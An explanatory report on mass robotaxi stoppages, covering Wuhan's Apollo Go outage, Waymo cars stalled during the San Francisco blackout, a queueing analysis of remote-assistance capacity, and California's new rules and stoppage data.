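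The police statement attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. A July column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that made them stop where they were. This explanation fits what passengers heard from the cars and from customer service, but it is not an official finding. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. By 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

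The stoppage led the Chinese government to suspend new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks later (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The government had lifted the suspension by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts at the start of August but, according to FintecDaily, avoided the busy centre.

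### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stayed connected and were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. But they sometimes also sent requests to remote assistance staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

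In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first signals failed, and the cars crossed them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers slowed |
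| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended rides and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots |
| Next day | Service resumed, except where the power was still out |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule usually worked. But the requests to staff arrived together, and as staff fell behind, some cars waited at intersections for permission to proceed when they could probably have done so safely without it.

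Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car on average. Several accounts of the blackout confuse stops with cars and report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic human drivers.

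At least three stalled Waymos also hindered emergency responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo staff later said they had not cancelled trips immediately because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

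### How a small rise in requests creates a long queue

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo does not publish how often cars ask for help or how long an answer takes. If 70 agents handled all requests and spent an average of 30 seconds on each, they could answer 140 requests per minute.

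```
load  =  (requests per minute × minutes per request) / number of agents
```

The table shows the average wait under the standard model for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive independently at random times.

| Requests per minute | Load | Average wait before an agent responds |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 90% | 1 second |
| 133 | 95% | 5 seconds |
| 139 | 99% | 56 seconds |
| 147 | 105% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

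At 133 requests per minute, the system seems to work well. At 147, about a tenth more, requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them, and the queue grows by 7 per minute. After 40 minutes the queue holds 280 requests, and a new one waits 2 minutes. After three hours, a new request waits 9 minutes. The agents are still working as fast as before, and each car is still following the same cautious rule.

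A large pool of agents becomes overloaded with little warning. With 70 agents, one is nearly always about to become free, so waits stay short until the load is almost 100%. A manager who watched only the average wait would see a figure of 5 seconds shortly before the system failed.

Stopped cars can also create more requests. Suppose every 20 requests lead to one more, from a car stuck behind a waiting car. The extra requests lead to others at the same rate, so 133 original requests per minute become 133/(1 − 0.05), or 140, which uses up all the spare capacity.

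The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 per minute over the 11 hours in Waymo's count. Even if every crossing had led to a request, the added requests would have averaged only 8% of the capacity in this example. The real requests were probably concentrated in the evening, but the backlog still suggests that Waymo had little spare capacity or that agents needed much longer than 30 seconds to judge a dark intersection.

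Rushing the agents would also be risky. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since introduced an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that staff can step in sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information about why the signals are dark, so they request confirmation less often. In the example, this would cut the number of requests, which is more reliable than adding agents because it works however many cars are in the area. It also means that cars make more decisions without confirmation, in keeping with Waymo's wider move towards assertive driving.

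However, the change only addresses dark traffic signals. In an earthquake, cars could face damaged roads, crowds and diverted traffic at once, and marking the region as blacked out would not help them with these problems. Koopman raised the same worry, asking what would happen if thousands of robotaxis stopped after an earthquake.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith says he has seen companies across the industry use inadequate systems to sort and assign robotaxis' requests for help. He argues that these systems can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those due to a shortage of staff. He also noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until another one does. Helping the car at the front first would clear the jam faster, but this is difficult if the system treats every car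 as independent.

Smith also points out that remote assistance would have been unavailable if the power cut had taken down wireless communications. San Francisco could then have had a stoppage like the one in Wuhan. Even with a working connection, a car may not follow remote advice if its software classifies the manoeuvre as unsafe.

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and described better training for its hotline staff and a new system for ranking problems by urgency. It also agreed with city officials that first responders should not have to remove its cars. But it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars each remote worker covers or when it would have more capacity for surges.

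KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, said that firefighters could not always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote staff who did answer sometimes could not move the car. Supervisor Myrna Melgar called Waymo's support system adequate for "the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The queue example supports this distinction, since staffing that keeps waits short on a normal day can fail when demand rises slightly.

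### Later incidents with different causes

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours.

Waymo said that congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The incident differed from the blackout because human drivers were also stuck and neither account gives evidence of a backlog of requests. The cars may at first have just been caught in the jam, but those with flat batteries became obstacles themselves. The fix for dark signals would not have helped, but keeping cars away from the event or sending them in with more charge might have.

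In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person was directing traffic. The second problem is closely related to the blackout, when police had to direct traffic by hand. A car with information about the outage can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that rule is wrong if an officer is waving through traffic from another road.

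The recall also involved cars that were not cautious enough. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing the traffic behind it. The shared cause is that the cars misjudged what a person wanted them to do, which can make them stop unnecessarily or keep going when they should stop. Hogan gives no count of either error, so the recall does not show how often such confusion causes a standstill.

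### Minimal risk condition

When an automated car cannot continue its trip, it is supposed to enter a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars do this, typically by pulling over, when the cars cannot reach remote staff in time. But in Wuhan, the cars stopped in the middle of the road.

Smith has argued for four years that the definition of "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard for acceptable stops. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that divides driving automation into levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the system must handle its own failures. Smith argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it either keeps moving safely while waiting for advice or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live lane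 where a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label, because the car depends on a person to resolve the problem.

A car that stops in a lane will not drive into anything, but drivers behind it may not stop in time, as happened in the rear-end collisions in Wuhan, and passengers on an elevated road may have no safe way to leave. Braking is a safe fallback in the protocol of Cai and colleagues only because every car follows the protocol, which human drivers do not.

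The number of cars that stop at once also matters. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each stops in a lane for 5 minutes once every 1,000 hours, independently of the others. On average, only 0.08 cars are stopped at any moment, so usually none are. If a shared fault stops all 1,000 together, the same fallback can block much of the city. An engineer who assessed each car's risk separately would miss this. In TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), industry analysts similarly suggested that the "safe stop" mechanism may not have allowed for the effect of a large failure on public traffic.

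### How many stalled cars can block a city?

The official accounts of the blackout give no estimate of how many stalled cars would block a city. The number would depend on where the cars stopped, since a dozen in one intersection can close it, as Cruise's did, while fifty at the kerb might make little difference.

One stopped car can block a narrow street. The streets in the earlier gridlock example each held 12 cars. If a robotaxi stops at the far end of such a street's only lane and 10 cars enter per minute, the street fills in 72 seconds and the queue reaches the intersection behind it. If drivers enter that intersection anyway, they can start a gridlock that continues after the robotaxi drives away.

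In this example, the street fills in less than two minutes, but the CPUC's data include only stops that last at least two minutes. An estimate for a real city would need the location and length of each stop, including short ones, and the traffic on each street.

### Rules on obstruction and response times

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Previously, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. The DMV can now also order a company to reduce its fleet, restrict its area or hours, or require a person in the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes these and other changes.

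- **Telephone line.** From 1 July 2026, companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation.
- **Voice link.** Responders standing near a car must be able to reach remote staff through it within 30 seconds.
- **Fallback plan.** Companies must describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how a car makes a controlled stop if it cannot reach one.
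- **Notices of noncompliance.** Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company normally has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, but the rules specify no penalty.

Local emergency officials can also order companies to keep their cars out of an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving such an order.

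During the blackout, the longest wait for a call to be answered was more than 100 times the new 30-second limit. Answering faster may still leave a car stopped, because most of Waymo's remote staff can only give advice. Only its US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Ordering cars to leave an area also does little for those already stuck there.

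In June 2026, China was completing a mandatory national standard that deals more directly with the suspected cause of the Wuhan stoppage. According to the 数智研究社 column, the standard requires a car's onboard system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Operators would therefore not be allowed to leave the problem to remote staff, but whether the standard prevents another mass stoppage depends on whether regulators accept stopping in a live lane as reasonable.

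### Stoppage data and what videos cannot show

When the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in 2023, it did not require the company to report street-blocking incidents. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to the omission. The CPUC added the requirement in 2024. Companies must now report "stoppage events", in which a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that, without an expert review, it is often impossible to tell whether a car needed help, because a car that received help might have moved on its own.

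The public still cannot see all of this data. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists reports up to June 2026, with parts redacted while the agency reviews Waymo's confidentiality claims. Waymo also withheld its blackout figures at first, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later released them voluntarily, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the fleet-wide stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

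The DMV now collects data on "vehicle immobilizations", which it defines as cases where a car stopped in an active traffic lane and a person had to retrieve or drive it. Under this definition, the blackout would have produced at most about 64 immobilizations instead of 1,593 stoppages, because nearly all the cars eventually drove on by themselves. This narrower count would show how often the cars needed rescue, but it would miss most of the delay caused by the remote-assistance queue. The DMV reports also include useful information on whether several cars from the same company became immobilized at the same time.

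The complete figure of 1,593 stops is hard to interpret without a normal day for comparison. The blackout caused most of them if the same area normally had 100 such stops on a Saturday, but a much smaller share if it normally had 1,000. Dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, since many stops happened elsewhere and one car could stop several times.

Videos are even less informative. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes one in which a woman waited for 50 minutes behind two Waymos that did not move at a green light. The video shows that a long stoppage can happen with working signals, but it doesn't show how many times Waymos moved off normally that day, or how often human drivers block a lane for as long. The standoff between three Waymos attracted more than 3.9 million views, which reflects how amusing or alarming people found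 it.

Public reports can also make stoppages look rarer than they are. San Francisco officials argued in 2023 that most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and that many witnesses would not think to call 911. Videos and complaints may therefore overstate or understate how often stoppages happen, depending on what people choose to film and report.

Comparing stoppages over time also requires a rate, such as stoppages per trip. People requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in California in the last quarter of 2025, 40% more than in the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. If stoppages had also risen by 40%, the cars would have been as reliable per trip as before, but the city would have had 40% more blocked lanes. An ambulance crew would care about the total on its route, even if the rate per trip, which would matter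 most to passengers, had stayed the same.
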